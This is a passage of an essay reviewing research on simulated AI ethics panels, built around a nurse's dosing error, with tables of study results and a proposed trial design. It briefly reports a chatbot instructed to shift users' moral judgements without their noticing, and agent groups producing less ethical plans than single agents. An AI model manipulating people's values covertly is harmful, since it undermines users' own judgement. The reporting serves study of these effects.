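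Because the researchers intervened inside the model, the result shows more than a correlation between good answers and lively traces. Strengthening the feature produced more objections and checking, and the statistical analysis suggests that the checking accounted for part of the gain. In a separate experiment, models rewarded only for correct answers developed more of this conversational style. So the several voices in one model's text are not always decoration added after the answer.

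Whether this helps with ethics is less clear. In the numbers game, the model can test each attempt against the target, but it has no such target for a verdict like "report the error". Lee and colleagues found that verification and working backwards, which help in mathematics, were less common in successful reasoning about values than in unsuccessful reasoning. They also found that unsuccessful traces more often settled on one side early and stuck to it. A well-timed objection might help with that, but Kim and colleagues' experiment didn't test it.

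Voices that arise while a model is working on a problem also differ from voices that a user requests. If a reasoning model settles on a recommendation before it writes the panel's first speech, the panel's objections may still be useful to the manager, but they cannot change the recommendation.

### What "genuine reasoning" could mean

People who argue about whether a panel "really" reasons may be using different standards. Several of these standards can be tested, and the table shows how the manager could apply them to the dosing error. The manager should run each version several times, each time in a new conversation.

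| What genuine reasoning would require | Change to the prompt | Result that would count in the panel's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts depend on the stated reasons | The nurse cited the lookalike vials, so say that the vials looked different | The nurse recommends a report less often, or gives a different reason for it |
| Irrelevant details make no difference | Swap the order of the options | The votes stay the same |
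| Relevant details do make a difference | Say that the colleague has already reported the error | The panel discusses what to do next |
| Verdicts fit together across cases | Say that the patient was seriously harmed | Personas that would report a harmless error would report this one too |
| The storyteller has no special influence | Tell the same facts from the colleague's side | The recommendation stays the same |

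Removing a reason is the hardest of these tests to interpret. The nurse may have had two sufficient reasons for a report, such as the vials and the patient's right to know. The verdict could then stay the same without the first reason, as it would for a person. Removing both reasons in a further version would be a better test, if the case still makes sense without them.

The comparison between a harmless and a harmful error follows an idea in *Ethical Risks of Large Language Models in Medical Consultation* (2026). One of its questions lists five procedures in reproductive medicine, from in vitro fertilisation to fusing a horse egg with human sperm, and asks which are explicitly prohibited. Its researchers argue that anyone who thinks a milder procedure is prohibited should think the same of the more extreme ones, and they report that models departed from this logic. The example is imperfect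 because regulations sometimes prohibit a milder act without explicitly prohibiting a worse one. In the dosing case, however, it is hard to see why anyone would report a harmless error but conceal the same error after it seriously injured the patient.

Passing all five tests wouldn't satisfy everyone. Rivelli requires somebody to endorse an argument and take responsibility for it, and changing the prompt can't measure that commitment by the speaker. Others may think reasoning requires understanding or conscious thought. But a panel that failed most of the tests would be a poor guide even for someone who set those questions aside.

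A human decision-maker might fail some of them too. A manager who likes the colleague could decide within seconds not to report them, spend the evening finding respectable reasons, and sincerely believe that those reasons settled the matter. Kim and colleagues cite Mercier and Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved mainly as a social activity, in which knowledge comes from arguing with people who see things differently. On this account, finding reasons after the verdict matters less if other people then challenge them and the person is willing to change course. The ward manager could ask another manager what is wrong with the reasons for staying silent, or describe the same error as if a colleague they dislike had made it.

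## How the answers compare with those of a single human

An imperfect panel could still be worth using if the ward manager would make worse decisions alone. To find out, researchers would have to give the same ethical cases to a simulated panel and to individual people, then compare the decisions. No one seems to have published such a trial, although limited searches of a preprint server and a medical database could have missed one.

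The closest studies mostly test single model answers without a panel. They also rarely compare the model with one person making a decision. The human answers usually come from a newspaper columnist, the majority view of five physicians, or hundreds of survey participants, none of whom had to carry out what they recommended. These studies can show how a model's plain answer compares with human judgement, but readers have to infer the effect of adding a panel.

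### A newspaper columnist and GPT-4

The most closely matched comparison of written advice is now mainly of historical interest. For *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice*, Christian Terwiesch and Lennart Meincke took 20 dilemmas from Kwame Anthony Appiah's column in the New York Times. In one, a man has never told his spouse, a hard-working doctor, about a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. All 20 appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model couldn't have memorised Appiah's replies. The researchers gave it one of his other replies as a sample of his style, and it wrote one answer to each dilemma. Its answers averaged 323 words, and Appiah's averaged 343.

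The readers were 100 online participants, 90 MBA students and 18 experts (13 academics and five clergy). They were not told who had written the advice. Some rated one piece of advice at a time, from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). Others read both pieces and chose the more useful one.

| Readers | Average rating, Appiah | Average rating, GPT-4 | Choices in favour of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
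| Online participants | 5.05 | 5.06 | 311 of 517 (60%) |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 135 of 263 (51%) |
| Experts | 4.94 | 4.92 | 61 of 110 (55%) |

Only the online participants' preference for GPT-4 was statistically significant. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, later reanalysed the data with slightly fewer students and experts. They estimated that readers rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher than Appiah's (95% confidence interval −0.26 to 0.48). So readers probably did not find one source's advice much more useful than the other's.

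The experts' results are much less conclusive. Only six experts gave ratings, and the interval for how often the others preferred GPT-4 runs from about 34% to 75%.

A usefulness rating measures how helpful advice seems to someone who imagines facing the dilemma. No one in the study followed the advice and reported what happened. Readers may also have called an answer useful because it was clear or kind, or because they already agreed with it. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that usefulness has several dimensions, such as being compassionate and easy to act on, which their scale combined.

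They also point out that averaging ratings penalises controversial advice. An answer that half the readers rate 7 and the other half rate 1 averages 4, so it ranks below a bland answer that everyone rates 5. They suggest that a bundle of conflicting viewpoints might serve people better than one safe answer. This is close to the argument for a panel, but they didn't test it.

The format also removed some of what a person can do. In the reply used as GPT-4's style sample, Appiah mentions consulting a scholar of Jewish law about inheritance. GPT-4 could imitate the tone of that reply but could not consult a scholar. Neither Appiah nor GPT-4 could ask the man why he had kept the secret for so long.

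### Who should get the kidney?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025; presented at the 2026 FAccT conference) compares choices instead of written advice. The team gave nine models hypothetical cases that earlier researchers had given to people, in which two patients need the only available kidney and the respondent chooses one. The models gave single answers without personas, and their earlier answers stayed in the chat.

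In the first 14 cases, the patients differed in age, drinking or number of dependents. When only age or only drinking differed, the models generally preferred the younger patient or the lighter drinker, as most people did. Their choices matched people's less closely when the number of dependents differed, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the patient with fewer dependents.

Another set used eight kinds of patient. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either was healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The researchers ran each model 30 times on all 28 pairings and compared its choices with those of 289 people. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, whatever else differed. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People seemed more flexible. They usually put age first but ranked a healthy 70-year-old light drinker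 above a 30-year-old heavy drinker with a history of cancer.

A fixed priority like this would be a serious fault in an adviser on dosing errors, because the adviser might recommend saying nothing about an error whenever the patient was unharmed, regardless of the other facts. But the study compares a model with a crowd, and a crowd's answers can look flexible even if each person in it follows a fixed priority.

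Suppose 60% of people always decide by age, breaking ties by drinking and then health. The other 40% always decide by drinking, breaking ties by age and then health. The table shows how many of the other seven kinds of patient each of the four middle-ranked kinds would beat.

| Patient | Wins if age comes first | Wins if drinking comes first | Average for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, heavy drinker, healthy | 5 | 3 | 4.2 |
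| 70, light drinker, healthy | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 30, heavy drinker, cancer in remission | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| 70, light drinker, cancer in remission | 2 | 4 | 2.8 |

This imaginary group ranks the patients in the same order as the study's participants, even though every member is as rigid as the models. The real participants may well have weighed the traits against one another, but researchers can't tell from a group ranking. They would need results for individuals to compare a panel with one ward manager.

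The same problem affects the figures on disagreement. In the first 14 cases, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6.2% for the eight models listed. People would be expected to disagree with one another more than a model disagrees with itself. Dickerson and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that organisations will ask the same model repeatedly. That matters more for a hospital group that gives every ward the same chatbot, because a bad priority would affect every ward, than for one manager deciding one case.

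### Coin flips and missing information

The researchers then added the option to flip a coin. People used it fairly often across all the cases, while most models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models, but still much less than people. When the researchers replaced the coin with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", the models still rarely chose them.

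A coin flip can be a fair way to choose between equal claims, but it can also be a way to avoid blame, so it isn't necessarily the wiser answer. In a Penn State news release, *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), Hosseini suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. The manager dealing with the dosing error doesn't have the option of flipping a coin, and putting off the decision leaves the lookalike vials on the trolley and the patient uninformed.

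The result for "I need more information" is more relevant to the ward. If a model rarely chooses that option, it may also recommend a report without first asking how the colleague picked the wrong vial. But in these cases the models had only a few facts about each patient and no way to get more, so the result is weak evidence of how they would behave in an open conversation.

A panel can also express uncertainty by splitting its vote. A split might mean that the case is hard, or only that the prompt specified panelists who disagree. Models can also be trained to express indecision, but they may do so in the wrong cases. Dickerson and colleagues trained four small models on choices by 132 people. Before training, none expressed indecision. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60% of their indecisive answers came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also failed to express indecision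 in more than 75% of the cases where the person had been undecided. A persona told to voice doubts could likewise sound humble while raising doubts that have little to do with what makes the case difficult.

Some choices depended on how the questions were presented. Describing Patient B before Patient A changed Claude 3.5 Haiku's preference in 5 of the 14 cases, but never changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In the cases with eight kinds of patient, GPT-4o treated drinking as more important than age when all the questions were in one chat, but reversed that order when each question was in a new chat. A manager who discusses several incidents in the same conversation might therefore get different priorities from one who starts a new conversation for each incident.

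### Physicians and ethicists

Comparisons in medical ethics are closer to the ward manager's situation, but they are small. For *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025), Mugu, Carr and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic wrote 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy, including consent, confidentiality and refusal of treatment. Five physicians and three models answered them without seeing one another's answers. The models gave single answers to prompts that included some role-play, and the researchers compared each model with the physicians' majority.

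They used Cohen's kappa, in which 0 again means agreement no better than chance.

| Model | Cases where it first agreed with the physicians | Kappa | Cases where it agreed after prompt changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 27 of 44 | 0.32 | 39 of 44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26 of 44 | 0.14 | 40 of 44 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 22 of 44 | 0 | 38 of 44 |

The physicians agreed well with one another (0.77), and so did the three models (0.73), but the models often agreed on an answer that most of the physicians rejected. The physicians weren't necessarily right, since they specialised in emergency medicine, surgery and radiology, not ethics, and may have shared local habits. Still, a manager who took agreement among the models as a sign of what experienced clinicians would say could be misled.

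The improvement in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because Mugu and colleagues revised the prompts until they could get no more answers to match, then reported results on the same 44 cases without testing the revised prompts on new ones.

In one example of a revised question, a teacher takes a nine-year-old girl with a broken elbow to hospital, where she needs surgery that isn't urgent. When asked whether the surgeon could proceed, Gemini said yes, because an operation was in the girl's interest. When the revised question asked whether the surgeon had "the necessary consent and authority", Gemini said no, because her guardian had to consent. The revision nearly states the consideration that the model had missed, and a physician who knows to ask about consent hardly needs the answer. A hospital lawyer on a simulated panel might raise the point without a hint from the user,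 which would be an advantage over the plain answer, but the study didn't test this.

*Putting AI to the Test*, from the University of Miami Miller School of Medicine, describes a comparison of five chatbots with one person, the ethicist Kenneth Goodman, who was one of the study's three authors. The comparison used only three scenarios, again with single answers.

In the first case, a patient refuses robotic surgery, which is now the standard of care, but the surgeon is no longer confident that she can operate without the robot. All five chatbots accepted conventional surgery as a legitimate option. Goodman thought the patient should have the standard treatment or go to another hospital. The second case was about ending treatment for a patient who could no longer make decisions and had not named a surrogate. The chatbots suggested leaving the decision to the physicians or an ethics committee,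 while Goodman insisted on a surrogate, usually a relative or friend, whom the hospital must find. In the third case, four chatbots rejected using a chatbot as a patient's surrogate, and the fifth changed the subject. Goodman was more open to it, if the software could report what the patient would have wanted.

Three cases and one ethicist can't establish who gives better advice, and the chatbots' answers in the first two cases are not obviously unreasonable. Still, Goodman's answers show what one well-informed person can add. In the first case, he took into account that surgeons lose skills they no longer practise. In the second, he knew that the law typically sets out how hospitals should find a surrogate.

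*Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared four models and four non-experts with published expert opinions on dilemmas in research ethics. The researchers scored each answer by how closely its text resembled the experts'. The non-experts scored well below the models on shared wording but about the same on similarity of meaning. The non-experts' answers were so short that the researchers could use only one of the five sections into which they had divided the experts' opinions.

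This measure favours models. Du and colleagues had language models rewrite the expert opinions in a standard format before the comparison, which may have made their wording more like a model's. A short reply such as "Tell the patient, then fix the label" would score poorly for shared wording even if it contained every important point. A good suggestion that the expert had overlooked would also lower the score.

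*Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of model could affect any comparison with a single human, although the audit had no human participants. Five models each answered yes or no to 60 invented cases, three times per case. The median case was only 18 words long. Pairs of models gave the same answer in 79% of comparisons (kappa 0.55).

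At least one model disagreed with the others in 27 of the 59 cases that all five answered. In 13 of these, the only dissenter was Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller than the others. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 therefore all agreed in 45 of the 59 cases, or about three quarters. In the other 14, a manager might get a different recommendation by using a different model. The researchers read the reasons in seven cases where all five models answered no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially.

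### How consistent one person is

A simulated panel can give a different answer on a second run, as critics often point out. This is a disadvantage only if people are more consistent, and the evidence that they are is poor.

Most of the human variation in these studies is between people. The Mayo physicians sometimes disagreed, and the quality of the non-experts' answers varied widely from one person to another. These differences matter to the colleague on the ward, whose treatment may depend on which manager is on duty that night, but they don't show whether one manager would decide the same way twice. To test that, researchers have to give the same people the same cases again, as Boerstler and colleagues did with kidney allocation over several sessions. Dickerson and colleagues, who reused those cases, describe people's preferences in the controversial ones as unstable.

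Models can appear very consistent when given the same case repeatedly. In the audit by Mitsuyama and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer in all three runs of every case it answered. GPT-5 did so in 95% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 90% and DeepSeek-R1 in 85%. The audit used a temperature of 0 to reduce variation, which people usually can't do in an ordinary chat. Panels may also vary more than single answers, as the simulated surgery department did when its chair had no persona.

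Stability isn't always a good sign. Like the autocratic chair in that department, Llama-3-8B mostly gave one answer. It answered no in 83% of the cases, and its answers never changed between runs. A manager may also have good reason to change an answer. They could have spoken to the colleague or seen how the last report turned out since the first judgement. A second run of the panel doesn't draw on the first, or on any new information, unless the user supplies it.

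Someone who saw the case two weeks ago may remember their answer and repeat it to seem consistent, while a model in a new chat has no access to its earlier answer unless the software has a memory feature. A fair test would therefore change names and other irrelevant details before giving people the case again.

### A panel and one person side by side

The next table compares a simulated panel with one person, such as the ward manager. "Measured" means a study tested something close to the claim, usually with single model answers or survey participants. "Inferred" means the claim follows from how the set-up works or from research on a different task.

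| | Simulated panel | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth of considerations | Inferred: roles add kinds of opinion that repeated plain answers omit, but from a narrow range of values | Unknown for ward managers; non-experts write much shorter answers than experts |
| Consistency across repeats | Measured in similar systems, with results from very stable to very unstable | Measured for kidney allocation, where preferences in controversial cases were unstable; unknown for dosing errors |
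| Knowledge of particulars | Inferred: limited to the prompt and any records the software can open | Inferred: includes things that nobody has written down, but also friendships and grudges |
| Expressed uncertainty | Measured for single answers, which were rarely indecisive; unknown for panels | Measured for survey participants, who were indecisive more often |
| Ability to ask questions | Inferred: can list useful questions if the prompt asks for them, but can't talk to the colleague | Inferred: can talk to the colleague; unknown how often a busy manager does |

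Only four of the ten cells contain a measurement, and none comes from ward managers or a panel of moral experts. The cells on particulars and questions most favour the manager, and nobody has tested either. A manager can find out how the two vials came to be in the same drawer, but at the end of a night shift they may decide without checking.

It is also hard to tell whether the panel or the manager considers more. Five experts will usually produce a longer list than one tired person, but people don't write down everything they take into account. The manager may have thought of the colleague's family and not mentioned it. Researchers who count only the written points would underestimate how much the manager considered, and might overestimate a panel that lists many points without weighing them.

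### A fair trial

A trial could fill most of these gaps. It would need real incidents that no one has published, so that the model can't have seen them in training, and at least four arms:

| Arm | Who decides | What they have |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model, in a plain answer | The case description |
| 2 | The same model, as a panel with fixed roles | The same description |
| 3 | One ward manager | The same description |
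| 4 | One ward manager | The same description and the panel's discussion |

Comparing arms 1 and 2 shows what the panel format adds. Comparing arms 2 and 3 provides the direct comparison that is missing so far. Comparing arms 3 and 4 shows whether reading the panel helps a manager, though a plain answer might help just as much. If the budget allows, a fifth arm should test this with managers who read the plain answer.

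Arm 1 is essential because adding agents can make a plan less ethical. In *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026), human annotators rated 74 proposals for consultancy scenarios without knowing whether one agent or a group had produced them. They rated the groups' proposals as less ethical, even when the researchers left out 14 cases in which the single agent had refused the task. An automated grader also gave groups lower scores, averaging 0.42 compared with 0.85 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1. The study used business tasks rather than ethics panels, but its results are a good reason not to assume that the panel will at least match the plain answer.

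To test which arm produces better questions, the researchers could leave a few important facts out of every description, such as the lookalike vials and the double shift. Each arm could then submit up to five questions before deciding, and a researcher with the full file would answer them. The managers would lose some of their advantage in a written exchange because they couldn't see the colleague go quiet. In some cases, an actor could play the colleague and answer in person or by text message.

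Every arm would then submit a plan of at most 300 words under the same headings: what to do, why, and what remains uncertain. The limit keeps the panel from scoring higher just because its plan is longer. A human editor should remove phrases such as "the care ethicist argued", which would reveal the source. Expert readers should also guess the source of each plan after scoring it, because some of Terwiesch and Meincke's experts and students suspected that a machine had written part of the advice.

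The scorers should include clinical ethicists, experienced ward staff and patient representatives. They could use weighted criteria like those in *MOREBENCH* and follow the rule given to annotators of the consultancy proposals, to judge what a proposal would do and not how it was worded. Otherwise a plan that mentions compassion could outscore one that arranges for somebody to sit with the colleague.

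One scorer per plan isn't enough. In *PrinciplismQA* (2025), three clinical experts graded 480 answers to questions in medical ethics, and their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If that figure describes the reliability r of one expert's scores, the average of k experts has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is 0.86 for three experts and 0.91 for five. Averaging reduces careless errors and differences in strictness, but it can also hide real moral disagreement. If the ethicists favour telling the patient before the hospital has investigated, and the ward staff favour waiting, the researchers should report both views instead of an average that neither group holds.

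If two arms each produce a plan for every case, the study needs about (2.8 / d)² cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, where d is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of those differences. A fairly small difference of 0.3 would take about 87 cases. With 44 cases, as in the Mayo study, the difference would have to be about 0.42, and with three, the study could detect only a very large one. The researchers should also run the model several times on each case, and bring back some of the managers a few weeks later to judge disguised versions of cases they have already seen.

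None of this would show what happens after a decision. The hospital knows how the incident turned out under the choice somebody made, but not how it would have turned out under other choices. The researchers also couldn't let a model decide real incidents, because no one could hold it responsible.

The researchers could, however, follow up arms 3 and 4 in practice. Managers on randomly chosen wards would get access to the panel for a year, while the other wards carried on as usual. The researchers could then compare how soon the hospital fixed the causes of errors, how many patients heard about a mistake in their care, and how many of the colleagues involved later left the ward. A change in the number of reports would be harder to interpret, because a rise could mean either that there were more errors or that staff were more willing to admit them. An anonymous staff survey before and after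 the year would help distinguish the two.

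## Do readers take fluent multi-voice text for deliberation?

A ward manager who reads a panel's discussion of the dosing error may make a better decision, or may only feel surer of the same one. Sceptics expect the second, because the text looks like the minutes of a meeting that never took place. Their worry is a chain of four claims:

1. Five named voices that recommend a report look like five people who reached that view separately.
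2. When the voices disagree along the way, the reader assumes that every side has had a fair hearing.
3. A consensus at the end then looks like the result of the argument.
4. The reader, who thinks that experts have already gone over the case, checks less.

Researchers have tested parts of the first and third claims. The second is mostly conjecture, and the evidence for the fourth comes from ordinary chatbots.

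### The same arguments from one voice or several

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had just over 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents always agreed with one another, siding with the participant on one topic and against them on the other. A single agent presented the same scripted arguments that three or five agents took turns presenting, so the number of arguments can't explain the results.

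When the agents opposed the participants, three agents moved opinions 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale, while a single agent moved them 0.16 points away from it. Three agents also had more effect than one on opinions about video games, but not about self-driving cars. Five agents did not change opinions significantly more than one did.

The extra voices seem to have influenced people through social pressure. One participant reported feeling pressure to agree in the single-agent group, four in the three-agent group and six in the five-agent group. One person said the agents were like "mean girls but with AI". But about a third of each group found the opposing arguments convincing. Song and colleagues suggest that people see AI agents as one underlying system and so treat their agreement as repetition. If so, the manager might recognize that five matching votes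 are weak evidence and still feel awkward about going against them.

People respond differently when a question has a right answer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 participants predicted whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, and whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. They answered, read predictions and explanations from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The table shows how often participants who disagreed with the majority of five advisers switched to the majority's answer.

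| Task | All five agreed | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

Following a unanimous panel was often sensible here, because the advisers were separate statistical models that made partly different mistakes. But participants also followed unanimous panels that were wrong. On the income task with three advisers, participants who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time when all three advisers were wrong, and 60% when two were. Unanimity among five personas from one model deserves less weight, but a manager reading the transcript would see no warning of that.

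The researchers didn't assign agreement at random, so some of the difference may come from unanimous cases being clearer. Participants also saw finished predictions rather than a debate, so the results don't show whether a consensus looks more convincing after an argument. Neither experiment tested whether objections make a discussion look fair.

When Tsuchiya and Baba gave three advisers names, photographs and a conversational tone, participants relied on them about as much as on advisers without these features. Calling the nurse persona Maria therefore probably won't make the manager trust it more. An expert title might, but Tsuchiya and Baba didn't test one.

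*The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes evidence that people still rely too much on chatbots that combine conversation with web search, even though they have the tools to check the answers. It is unknown whether a panel format makes this overreliance worse.

### Trust in ethical advice before and after reading it

The best recent evidence on trust in AI ethical advice concerns single answers. Meincke and colleagues used the 2023 comparison with Appiah's column as a pilot, then ran a larger experiment with 642 online participants. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups and showed them five of the pilot's 20 dilemmas.

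| Group | What participants saw | Question | Choices in favour of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (219 people) | Only the dilemma | Would you prefer advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT? | 27.4% |
| B (211 people) | The dilemma and both pieces of advice, with their sources | Which advice is more useful? | 46.8% |
| C (212 people) | The same, without the sources | Which advice is more useful? | 53.7% |

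The comparison between B and C is the cleaner one. Hiding the source raised the odds of choosing GPT-4's advice by 38% (95% confidence interval 10% to 73%). When participants knew the sources, they rated Appiah's advice 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale. When the sources were hidden, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

The rise from A to B is larger but harder to interpret, because the question changed. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that someone might prefer to consult a person and still find a particular answer from GPT-4 more useful. The evidence for "algorithm aversion" is the seven-point gap between B and C. The paper uses that term for the 53.2% of choices for Appiah in group B, but a nearly even split between two good answers isn't a sign of aversion in itself.

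On four dilemmas, participants favoured the AI less often after reading its fluent advice. These dilemmas were less emotional, such as one about moving unattended beach gear, and Appiah had said clearly what to do while GPT-4 had been more abstract. The manager might also lose trust, with good reason, in a panel that gives abstract advice such as to balance compassion with accountability.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the advice's quality from the effect of its fluency. According to Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Appiah attributes the result to the AI being persuasive and finding a "cultural average". A test of fluency would have to keep the recommendation and reasons the same and change only the prose.

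A manager who writes the panel prompt is in much the same position as group B. A colleague who receives the discussion in an unlabelled email is closer to group C, except that the discussion also seems to come from five people. An "AI-generated" label would correct only part of that impression, so it would be better to add that one model wrote all five voices.

### Influence that people don't notice

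Advice can influence people who wouldn't have sought it. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Conitzer and colleagues (2020) gave people random feedback on their decisions about who should receive a kidney, but presented it as an AI's assessment. They found some evidence that the feedback changed people's judgements. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's advice influenced moral judgements even when people knew it came from a chatbot, and that participants underestimated its influence on them.

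The same three researchers tested whether the arguments caused this effect. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 1,269 people read advice on whether to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. The table shows how many thought it right to push him.

| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
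| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |
| "Moral advisor", with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| "Moral advisor", without an argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a large difference, but including an argument made no significant difference. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had read an argument rated the advice as more plausible (4.31 compared with 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). Reasons may therefore make people more comfortable with a judgement without making them more likely to adopt it. A panel supplies many more reasons, so it might have the same effect on the manager, but this is an inference from one artificial dilemma and two short chatbot answers from 2022.

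Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, report the opposite result about reasons. In their experiment, 165 participants judged 18 moral dilemmas, some without outside influence. Others first heard a supposed AI's bare answers, its answers with a sentence or two of justification, or the unanimous answers of six actors on a video call. The researchers conclude that the AI had more influence when it gave reasons, about as much as the human majority.

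Their measure makes this hard to assess. They describe it as the distance from the uninfluenced group's answers, and treat a small distance as conformity. But they designed the scripted answers to contradict that group's answers, so a small distance should mean that participants resisted. Unless the paper misdescribes the measure, the conclusion is backwards. A clearer result is that, with the actors, 56% of participants' spoken answers differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with under 3% in both AI groups. A manager who agrees with a simulated panel is probably sincere, because there is no audience to please.

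The influence may also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to change their judgements, and four with a control chatbot. Their judgements moved in the intended direction after talking to the first chatbot and stayed the same after the control. The effects were larger two weeks later. Participants didn't realise that the first chatbot had been instructed to persuade them, and rated the two as equally convincing. An ordinary panel prompt doesn't instruct the model to change the reader's judgement, so its effect could be much weaker.

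In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) found in two studies with 1,925 people in total that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but less effect on decisions based on negative emotions. People with a strong fear of being wrong were more easily influenced by both sources. A manager who is anxious about making a mistake may be especially likely both to consult a panel and to follow its advice.

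### An experiment on the panel format

The experiment by Song and colleagues comes closest to comparing a panel with a single voice presenting the same content, but their agents had no expert roles and never disagreed with one another. To test an ethics panel, researchers could have an editor turn one discussion of the dosing error into an essay. The editor would keep every fact, argument and objection, in the same order and at the same length, and remove only the speakers, for example by changing "the care ethicist objects" to "one objection is".

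Half of the readers would get the panel and half the essay. Within each half, some would read a version that ends in agreement and others a version that leaves the disagreement open. This would separate the effect of having several voices from the effect of ending in agreement.

Every version would cite a nonexistent study and make a recommendation that ignores the lookalike vials. Readers would give a decision and a confidence rating before and after reading, and could open the sources and the case file. The researchers would count how many readers looked for the study and how many noticed the vials. They would also ask readers how many independent opinions the text contained and whether it had treated every side fairly. These measures would cover all four steps in the sceptics' chain.

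If 40% of essay readers and 30% of panel readers looked for the false study, the researchers would need about 360 readers per format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. They should also include a version with a sound recommendation, because greater confidence isn't a fault if readers gain it only when the advice is good.

### How a panel could lower trust

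Defenders of panels can reply that a panel, unlike a plain answer, gives the reader objections to pursue. The best evidence for this comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), in which 68 people judged whether claims about COVID-19 were true. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for one side, chosen at random.

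Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with the debate and went from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. When the single adviser argued for the wrong answer to people who had started with the right one, only 49.3% of their judgements were still right at the end.

Debate also gave people a better sense of when they might be wrong. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Participants scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after sessions with the single adviser.

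The comparison favours debate, though, because the single adviser had to defend a false claim about half of the time. A model that is free to choose its side should be right more often. Debate's accuracy advantage was also clear only for people with mainstream views about COVID-19. For sceptical participants, it was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

The debaters in this study never reached an agreement, and the participant had to decide between them. That supports a panel that leaves its disagreements open more than one that ends with a joint recommendation. Tsuchiya and Baba's results on dissent also support this. In their five-adviser panels, a single dissenter significantly reduced how often participants switched their answers on the reoffending and dating tasks, and participants' final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks. With a three-to-two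 split, their confidence fell and their accuracy didn't improve. A manager might likewise find one good objection useful but a closely divided panel confusing.

Some weaker evidence also comes from a tool for job seekers in which a recruiter, a mentor and a moderator explain hiring decisions. *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) suggests that the contrasting views helped to prevent blind trust, but also notes that many participants were experienced chatbot users. It has no controlled comparison to separate the two explanations.

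### Checks for the ward manager

The failures described so far suggest six checks. None has been tested directly with an ethics panel, so the last column gives the closest evidence.

| Check | What it could reveal | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Write a judgement before reading | Whether the panel changed the manager's mind, and on which point | Untested: participants in the adviser and debate experiments all did this, so there was no comparison |
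| Ask for the plain answer first | What the panel adds, and whether its consensus is just the model's default stance | Untested as a check |
| Change the order of the voices | Whether the first speaker determined the verdict | Order effects tested in debates without expert roles; the check is untested |
| Replace one member | Which reasons appear only when a particular role is present | Effects of personas tested in a simulated surgery department; the check is untested |
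| Keep the dissent | An objection that the final recommendation leaves out | Partly tested: one dissenter reduced conformity on two of three prediction tasks |
| Verify every citation | A study, law or hospital rule that doesn't exist or has different content | False citations documented in ADEPT; the effect of checking on decisions is untested |

The manager could begin by writing "Report today, speak to the colleague first, not sure about telling the patient". Because people underestimate how much a chatbot influences them, a written note is a better record than memory. The note also has a drawback, since people who take advice tend to stick too closely to their own first estimates. Adding a line about what would change the decision, such as a punitive reporting system, might help.

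The plain answer should come from a separate conversation. If that answer already recommends a report and mentions the vials, the colleague's double shift and the patient's right to know, the panel's agreement adds little. The panel's extra length is justified if only the panel suggests asking the pharmacy to separate the vials tonight.

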